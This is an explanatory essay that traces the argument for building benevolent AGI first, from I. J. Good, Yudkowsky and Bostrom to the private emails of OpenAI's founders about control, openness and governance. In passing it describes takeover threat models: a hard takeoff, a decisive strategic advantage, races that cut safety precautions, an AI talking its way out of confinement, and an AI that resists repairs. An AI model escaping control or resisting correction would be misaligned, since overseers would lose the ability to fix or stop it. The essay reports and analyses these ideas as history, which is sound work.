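# Early OpenAI staff, the aim of building benevolent AGI first, and the mission-driven culture of AI labs

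## What did building benevolent AGI first mean, and where did the idea come from?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, announced it on 11 December 2015. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalls "15 nerds" trying to work out how to make progress. In 2019 the organisation added a profit-making arm, which capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit. In October 2025 it converted that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance a stated mission against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Vox put the foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's at 27%.

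OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its founders started a laboratory to pursue that goal because they believed that someone would build AGI, and that a careful and well-meaning group should therefore build it first. This reasoning can be called the build-first argument. Its oldest parts date from more than fifty years before OpenAI, and the people who first combined them disagreed about what to do.

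### The terms

AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while a 2023 statement of OpenAI's plans used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". The definition now has some commercial importance because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run through 2032 and cover any models that an independent panel has verified as AGI.

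Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. In his early writing, Altman called roughly the same thing "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under its second half, a world in which everyone survives under a tyranny that nobody can remove would count as an existential catastrophe.

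Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Bostrom described the problem to the interviewer Martin Ford as engineering AI systems to be "an extension of human will", so that they don't develop unforeseen objectives. A system aligned in this sense can still do terrible things if the people it serves want it to.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the build-first argument has five premises:

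1. AGI is possible, and fairly near.
2. Nobody can stop it.
3. Its effects depend on who builds it and how.
4. Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage.
5. The group making the argument is more trustworthy than whoever would otherwise get there first.

These premises mix two fears, which Altman separated in *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015). One is misuse, in which malevolent people use machine intelligence to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, for example. The other is what Altman called the "accident" case, in which people develop a superhuman system that then acts unpredictably. The claims that AGI is near and unstoppable apply equally to both. In the third premise, "how" is about accidents and "who" is mostly about misuse. A lasting advantage for the first builder makes both dangers worse, because neither a tyrant nor a faulty machine would then face a rival.

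Trustworthiness also has two parts. A group building AGI needs good intentions, so that it doesn't use the system to gain power, and good engineering, so that a bug doesn't cause harm. Even if it has convinced everyone of its benevolence, it must still give some reason to think it will get the engineering right. OpenAI's leaders have been frank that the engineering problem is unsolved, describing how to make a superintelligence safe as "an open research question" in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).

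Within a week of OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that its founders were confusing the fear of bad people using AI with the fear of AI that nobody can control. Altman had been asked about Dr. Evil, the film villain, getting hold of a powerful AI, and had answered that many AIs would act together to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied, in an essay that the Future of Life Institute republished as *Should AI be open*, that both sides kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". He argued that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who has it. OpenAI's 2023 statement separates the two dangers, listing a misaligned superintelligence as one source of grievous harm and an autocratic regime with "a decisive superintelligence lead" as another.

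People who say nobody can stop AGI may also disagree about whether stopping it would be good. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Someone who thinks it merely impossible might regret that AGI is being built and work on it only to keep worse people from building it, while someone who thinks it undesirable would want AGI even if it could be stopped. The two would behave alike until a workable way to stop AGI appeared. The word "forever" matters too, because a person can accept that no ban would last forever and still favour a twenty-year delay.

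### Good's last invention

The oldest part of the argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) foresaw machines that design better machines, and thought the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. This problem came to be called alignment half a century later.

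Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives the famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, according to passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

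The deduction shows that improvement continues, but not how fast or how far. If each redesign brought half the gain of the one before, an endless series of redesigns would add up to only twice the first gain. An explosion requires returns that hold steady or grow. In *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group on AI risk, KatjaGrace (2014) asked what makes intelligence different from money, since people invest money to get more money and the result is steady growth. One reader answered that redesigning one's own mind is a new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society.

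In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat restored two parts of Good's 1965 paper that people usually leave out when they quote it. In the opening sentence, Good wrote that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not claim to know how to control the machine, and hoped that it would explain how.

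Good therefore wanted the machine built early. Barrat attributes this to the Cold War, when nuclear arms, pollution and war had become too difficult for human thinking to solve and better thinking had to come from elsewhere. Good did not mention a rival builder here or claim that one group deserved to build the machine first. Five years later, Good (1970) proposed an association for dealing with the dangers and a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation.

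Late in life, Good changed his mind. In a biographical note for a 1998 award, written in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Barrat got the note from Good's assistant, who was probably the only other person who knew of it. The note is brief and partly playful, so it is weak evidence of Good's considered view. Still, it contains the premise that nobody can stop AI, in nearly the form that OpenAI's founders later gave it, and Good saw that premise as a reason for despair.

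### Yudkowsky's plan to build it

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, described how to reach the "Singularity", the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He thought the technology most likely to wipe out humanity was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Winning meant creating an AI, and even to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology". He proposed to do this with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. He wanted one by 2010, preferably by 2005, and stated that these dates were a deadline, not a forecast.

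The plan called for open-source software, a nonprofit that would raise money from Silicon Valley millionaires, and an AI industry whose profits would draw in more programmers. Supporters were also to be ready to fight AI regulation or evade it, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. Yudkowsky and two others founded the nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. In a note he later added to the plan, he dropped the open-source method in favour of a private research team.

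In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to develop the seed AI "which becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". The purpose on its tax forms, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. So fifteen years before OpenAI, a nonprofit already existed to build benevolent superhuman AI, and to build it first. It was tiny, and planned to start with one or two full-time developers.

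Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is the fullest early defence of this strategy and covers most of the five premises. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that "we" give up the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. Some countries might ban AI research, but as computing power got cheaper, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, and eventually of a lone hacker. He added that anyone who thought the world could give up computing should first show that it could give up nuclear weapons.

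Delay would also make matters worse, because better hardware makes AI easier to build by letting brute force substitute for understanding. More computing power does not obviously make AI easier to make Friendly, which Yudkowsky saw as a matter of architecture and depth of understanding. As computers improve, the skill needed to build AI eventually falls below the skill needed to build it safely, so a team could build AI without being able to make it safe. On this view, the best time to build Friendly AI was as soon as computers allowed AI at all.

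Yudkowsky thought regulation would do harm. He expected legislators to write rules that sounded absolute, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and he thought no court could check whether a design was Friendly. He preferred to trust a process in which the brightest researchers had the most advanced projects. He recommended "selective support", meaning picking the technology one likes and accelerating it.

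Yudkowsky thought a careful team would not lose the race. He estimated that Friendliness should take at most about a tenth of the programming effort of the rest of the project, too little to outweigh differences in funding or talent. A team might still want its AI to improve itself slowly, with pauses for checking, and he advised that this "controlled ascent" be quick enough not to give a serious advantage to a less careful project. He also allowed that this estimate would fail if there were a great surplus of computing power, and that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

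This aim rested on a comparison of risks. Yudkowsky wrote that people who regard every existential risk as equally unacceptable may prefer a course with a 95% chance of incurring a 90% risk and a 5% chance of no risk to a course with a certain risk of 20%. The first course carries an 85.5% chance of catastrophe overall, so the second is safer. Such reasoning can lead someone who fears AI to build it anyway. The comparison depends on how the percentages are estimated, and Yudkowsky's were only an illustration.

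Yudkowsky answered "Absolutely nobody!" when asked who should decide what counts as Friendly. He wanted an AI that took no orders from its programmers and gave their morality no more weight than anyone else's, which would make misuse of power another engineering problem. He expected the first such AI to become immensely powerful, probably as a single "Sysop", an operating system for the whole solar system. He had considered a world of many AIs, one for each community, but rejected it because one would eventually turn aggressor and overrun everyone without perfect defences. Fourteen years later, Altman's answer about Dr. Evil rested on the opposite expectation, that many AIs would restrain an aggressor.

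The Singularity Institute did not stay with the plan. It turned from speeding up AI to managing AI's risks in 2005, according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the organisation's later name), and the stated purpose on its tax forms changed in 2007. By 2011 it described its core mission as to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without specifying who would create that intelligence. OpenAI's mission is very nearly the same, with "AGI" in place of "smarter-than-human intelligence" and "all of humanity" in place of "society".

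### Bostrom and the decisive advantage

Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much larger public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, though people would have the advantage of making the first move. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive this century but did not claim that a breakthrough was close, and he wrote mostly about what would follow its arrival.

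His main contribution to the build-first argument is the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether the first project gets one depends mainly on how quickly AI improves. If a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. If that progress takes decades, several projects will probably make it at the same time. The premise that the first builder gains a lasting advantage therefore depends largely on the intelligence explosion being fast.

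Readers in a group that Katja Grace ran in 2014 tested this with numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would command the equivalent of a trillion dollars, still less than the world's militaries command. If it became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought such a firm would also be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid jump could bring a decisive advantage, particularly if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

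Another reader suggested that the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 might have let one side dominate the world. Grace agreed that this was plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group within it would have found domination hard. This distinction is relevant to arguments about companies, because a laboratory that builds AGI first does so inside a country whose government may have views about who keeps the advantage.

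In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also describes a "race dynamic" in which several teams, each reasoning that it must be first, cut precautions to improve their chances of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a later guide from the same reading group, added the correction that a team that expects to live in the world it wins will not abandon precautions entirely, but in many models will still cut them further than anyone would like. In a made-up example, a team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so its chance of a safe victory is 45%. Cutting corners would raise its chance of winning to 60% and lower its chance of avoiding disaster to 80%, which would raise its chance of a safe victory to 48%. A team that counts only its own safe victory as a good outcome will therefore cut corners. The less a team trusts its rivals, the closer it comes to counting that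 way, so believing that one's own group is the trustworthy one can intensify the race.

Bostrom drew a conclusion from this quite unlike Yudkowsky's. He favoured collaboration, which should slow progress, increase the sharing of safety ideas, reduce damage from conflict and make the results fairer. He discussed an international project that might need to work in almost complete isolation from the world. Since governments did not yet take the subject seriously enough for that, he suggested starting with a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity". He thought it best to get agreement early, before anyone knew who stood to gain most. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted parts of this in comments for the reading group. He argued that a secret international project makes less sense if AI comes slowly and in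 small steps, and that in practice safety and capability may not trade off as the simple model assumes.

I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all feared that nobody would be able to control a superintelligent machine, and all three expected people to keep trying to build one. Good came to think that nothing could prevent the loss of control. The young Yudkowsky set out to build the machine first, and Bostrom wanted the competitors to reach an agreement before the race began.

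### What Altman and Musk had read by early 2015

Musk's debt to this literature is publicly documented. On 3 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). ABC News reported that he made the comments after reading the book (Newcomb, 2014, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*). He also recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. Barrat's book has a chapter on Good, including the change from "survival" to "extinction". These recommendations don't prove that Musk finished either book, but together with his run of public warnings they make it unlikely that the subject was new to him in 2015. At that stage he proposed government regulation. The *Superintelligence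 FAQ* quotes him calling AI "our greatest existential threat", alongside similar warnings from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people from Bostrom's circle, and Musk attended. An open letter from the conference called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and many AI researchers signed it. Brundage took the number and quality of the signatures as a sign that the field might really care about safety. Musk then gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the former Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year,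 so the gift was about five times their combined annual budgets. The money was for safety research, and no one was yet offering to build AGI as the way to make it safe.

Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts in late February and early March. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, begins by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people now use, and might wipe them out without caring about them either way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. The Singularity Institute had made the same point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". Altman was unsure whether to expect such a machine in ten years or a hundred, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because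 it looked far off.

Altman's posts show that he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he called "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The second post refers to Yudkowsky's AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a person plays an AI that tries to talk its way out of confinement. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the former Singularity Institute, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. He singled out Dario Amodei, a researcher who would join OpenAI and later help to found its rival Anthropic. Altman doesn't mention Good or the Singularity Institute's early plan, and he may have known of both only at second hand.

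In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted a new agency to watch for groups making unusual progress, and safeguards such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no outside connection. He was not optimistic that these would prevent anything except honest mistakes. He also wanted generous public money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. He thought the first superhuman system should have rules against harming humanity and should detect other such systems being developed, but take no action against them. This is much more modest than Yudkowsky's Sysop, and Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of it.

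Altman's two posts already contain most of the premises for building benevolent AGI first. He wrote that humanity "will face this threat at some point" and that what happens with the first such system "will be very important". He thought a group of very smart people with a lot of resources would probably build it, most likely with American companies involved. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He did not say who the good guys were, and he did not propose in either post to build such a system himself. Less than three months later, he emailed Musk to ask whether someone other than Google should build it first.

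## What did OpenAI's founders tell one another in private?

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and expected to recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on the world's behalf and that the staff earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

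These messages are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose, and each side released documents to support its case. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the court copy of this exchange. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a post on LessWrong, arranges by date the emails made public by the end of 2024. LessWrong is a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place.

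In his blog posts Altman had written only of "the bad guys". Now he had a named rival, Google, and a plan to build AI. But even if nobody can stop AI, it doesn't follow that Google would be a bad company to build it. Altman's email gave no reason for thinking so, though Musk presumably didn't need one.

### The plan of 2015

Altman set out the plan in more detail on 24 June. The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and thought was the safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A team of seven to ten would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook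 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

The plan was to spread power over AI widely, yet five wealthy men who answered to nobody would decide the hard cases. Altman saw some of the danger. He wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, and he thought that whoever ran the laboratory probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. He was also planning a public letter on regulation, but proposed releasing it only after the laboratory was under way.

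*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) summarises more emails from that autumn, which emerged at the trial in 2026. In October Altman suggested a Safety Board, which would start with himself and Musk and add three others within a year. It would be a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be going the wrong way. On 20 November, before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

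Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", meant as the opposite of the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He was less sure about the legal form. In one email in November 2015 he wanted an independent charity, and in another he thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Both sides in the later lawsuit could cite these emails in support of their positions.

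### Openness and its critics

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Six days later, Scott Alexander argued against this policy in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test it for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who ignores the risk and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, anyone, including Dr. Amoral, can download the AI and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

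Alexander granted that openness could stop a sole owner of AI from gaining too much power, but only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month, leaving hardly any time when everybody could have their own AI. His main evidence was evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to produce people with nuclear weapons. If the last stretch needed few new ideas, a team with a cow-level AI might cover it mostly by adding computing power. An AI that seemed stable at the lower level might become unstable as it improved, and might resist repairs.

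He also argued that publishing AI research was a poor defense against a company using AI to seize power. If AI improves slowly, the government will notice the company getting strong and break it up or regulate it. But if AI improves so fast that the company could defeat the American military before anyone reacted, publishing the research would give every would-be tyrant the same chance.

The dilemma is a strong argument against publishing, but it assumes a government that is both alert and well-meaning. Alexander also found it hard to worry much about Google taking over the world when the alternative was extinction. But a permanent tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe, so the two outcomes may be closer than he allowed. Musk had a further reason to dislike the prospect of a Google victory. He testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" (Roytburg,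 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). If Page was indifferent between people and machines, a Google victory might not leave humanity in charge. However, this is Musk's account of a former friend, given in a lawsuit against a competitor.

On 2 January 2016 someone whose name remains secret sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and asked Musk for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other founders: Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had recruited from Google. Sutskever answered within the hour.

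He restated Alexander's argument fairly and didn't dispute it. Alexander had argued that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then releasing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

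So within a month of the launch, at least two founders regarded openness as temporary. They didn't keep this entirely private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, explaining that giving away research was best for now but that it might later be better to hold back a dangerous technology. He didn't mention that openness helped with recruiting. Altman had publicly defended openness by saying that many AIs would keep one another in check, but Sutskever privately wanted to continue it because it helped OpenAI hire.

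Sutskever's email only partly answers Alexander. Sharing early research probably did little harm. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, also judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial and the later ones complex. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. But Sutskever's policy works only if OpenAI can tell when to stop sharing. Under a hard takeoff, the warning might come very late, and OpenAI couldn't take back what it had already published.

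It also removed the safeguard that Altman had described in public. If OpenAI stopped sharing its science as it approached AGI, it might be the only organisation with AGI, with no equally able systems to restrain it. The outcome would then depend on who controlled OpenAI, which the founders did not argue about until a year and a half later.

### "Extreme mental stress"

Musk worried about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he told the other founders that its chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people in the world, work urgently, and achieve something significant within six to nine months. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that several hard problems remained.

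Three days later, in an exchange about pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy, and no other founder asked for any. Readers of the LessWrong compilation wondered why the founders particularly feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. One suggested that the real worry was a single dominant AI, as opposed to many AIs in many hands. That fits Musk's wording, but the same worry would apply to OpenAI if it reached AGI alone and kept the science to itself.

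Musk seems to have had some doubts about his own side too. In April 2016, when he asked the chipmaker Nvidia for an early supercomputer, he described OpenAI's goal as developing safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". That same month, he drafted a comment for The New York Times saying that OpenAI was created to keep AI's power away from "any one company or person".

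### The fight for control in 2017

The dispute began over money. In June and July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that progress now depended on running very large experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In as little as four years, he thought, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI if OpenAI had the right algorithm, but finding that algorithm might take another two to four years.

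He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he said, it would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He was applying the argument for building AGI first to hardware purchases, with the explicit goal of a lead over everyone else. Two years earlier, Altman had described the goal as a distributed future.

China soon joined Google as a reason to hurry. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's AI plans and warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed that OpenAI should change course. He sketched three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video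 game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event", and the founders began to negotiate the terms of a company.

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) lists Musk's demands as majority equity, absolute control and the chief executive position. The released messages support much of this. In early September Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60% of the shares. A table of proposed shareholdings from that month gives Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which leaves about 16% for everyone else. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall described the table as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, so the two had evidently accepted by then that Musk would own most of the company.

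On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he and his fellow early investors would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. Musk would hold a supermajority of the investors' votes. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members, and perhaps to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes.

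But Musk also wanted a rule that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a change, so Musk would lose his majority only if at least three of his four appointees voted for it. He may well have intended to dilute his power, as he said, but this structure would have left the decision largely with him.

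Most accounts of Musk's reasons for wanting control come from people who opposed him. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said that he had suffered in the past from not having full control, that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and, when discussing succession, that his children might control AGI. Musk's own explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, is that he was the largest donor, thought his share should reflect that, and was losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during the negotiations. A start-up investor in that position might ask for much the same terms, but all four men thought this company might build AGI.

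Brockman and Sutskever had already raised the problem with Zilis, who passed it on to Musk on 28 August. The two men could accept near-total control by Musk for two or three years if he gave the work enough of his time. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company.

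The talks resumed anyway. In notes of a September call, Sutskever stated the company's purpose while discussing company law: "mission is to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and "friendly" was Yudkowsky's word. This is the most compact statement of the build-first argument in any document from these years. Musk agreed that the new entity should be beholden to the mission, and added that they mustn't lose the "moral high ground". On 15 September, Birchall registered a company for the purpose on Musk's instructions.

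### The letter of 20 September

Five days later, when a final commitment was due, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of damaging the relationship. They also said they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because it had seemed hubristic to think seriously about the implications of success.

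They told Musk that the planned structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but during the negotiation he had shown them that control was extremely important to him. He insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he told them he hated the job. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so they would lose that power.

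They also wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, especially when other structures were available.

This argument holds even if Musk is a good man, because nobody can be sure what he will want once he has the power. It therefore applies to anyone, including Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote it. The case for building AGI first depends on one group being more trustworthy than its rivals, but the two men had noticed that good intentions at the start don't guarantee good behaviour at the end. They wanted rules that would hold even if the intentions changed, but didn't say what those rules should be.

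They questioned Altman about his motives. They praised his judgement and credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to drop the matter. But they hadn't been able to trust him fully, because they didn't understand his "cost function", the machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They asked why he cared so much about being chief executive, saying his stated reasons kept changing. They also asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

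Brockman and Sutskever also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and for thinking their equity was good enough not to worry about control. They compared this to the attitude of experts who dismiss AI safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. People rarely write such things to business partners for effect, so this passage is some of the best evidence in the correspondence that the two men took the danger seriously, and good evidence that money had influenced them.

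Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and called the letter the final straw. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was just "a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that his earlier offer was off the table, but he did not respond to the point about dictatorship.

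Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. No released email contains his answer about motives. Zilis spoke to him a day later and told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He also disliked how much they had told the rest of the staff, and he planned to take ten days away to decide how far he could work with them. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that the two men's doubts about Altman date from 2017, six years before the board briefly dismissed him.

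### From the split to the Charter

The founders stayed with the nonprofit for the time being, and it couldn't raise enough money. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, agreed. He added that if OpenAI couldn't compete seriously but kept publishing, it might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at far greater scale. Alexander had worried that openness would help the most careless rival, whereas Karpathy thought it would help the richest, Google, which OpenAI existed to beat.

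Brockman's reply that evening is the fullest private statement of what he thought the mission required. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, advise governments honestly and put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It should also make clear that it wasn't willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish. He believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, but five years later OpenAI was still calling the safety of superintelligence an open research question.

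The word "tool" invites suspicion, and Brockman had used similar language before. In November 2015 he told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to be about humanity winning rather than any one company, and that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. A person can believe in a cause and also notice that it is good for business, but the emails can't show which purpose would have come first if the two had conflicted.

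Musk's preferred solution was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February. That month Zilis wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports that Musk suggested discussing it by phone and doubted that he could slow Hassabis down in any meaningful way. Fear of Hassabis, who worked at a rival company, was strong enough that a well-placed adviser could regard hindering his work as a moral duty.

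In April Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." Several of the private arguments reappear in the draft as principles. OpenAI would avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", a milder version of the argument in the September letter. If a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research, for reasons of safety and security. Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, though he had also brought up recruitment, which isn't in the Charter.

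### How far to trust the emails

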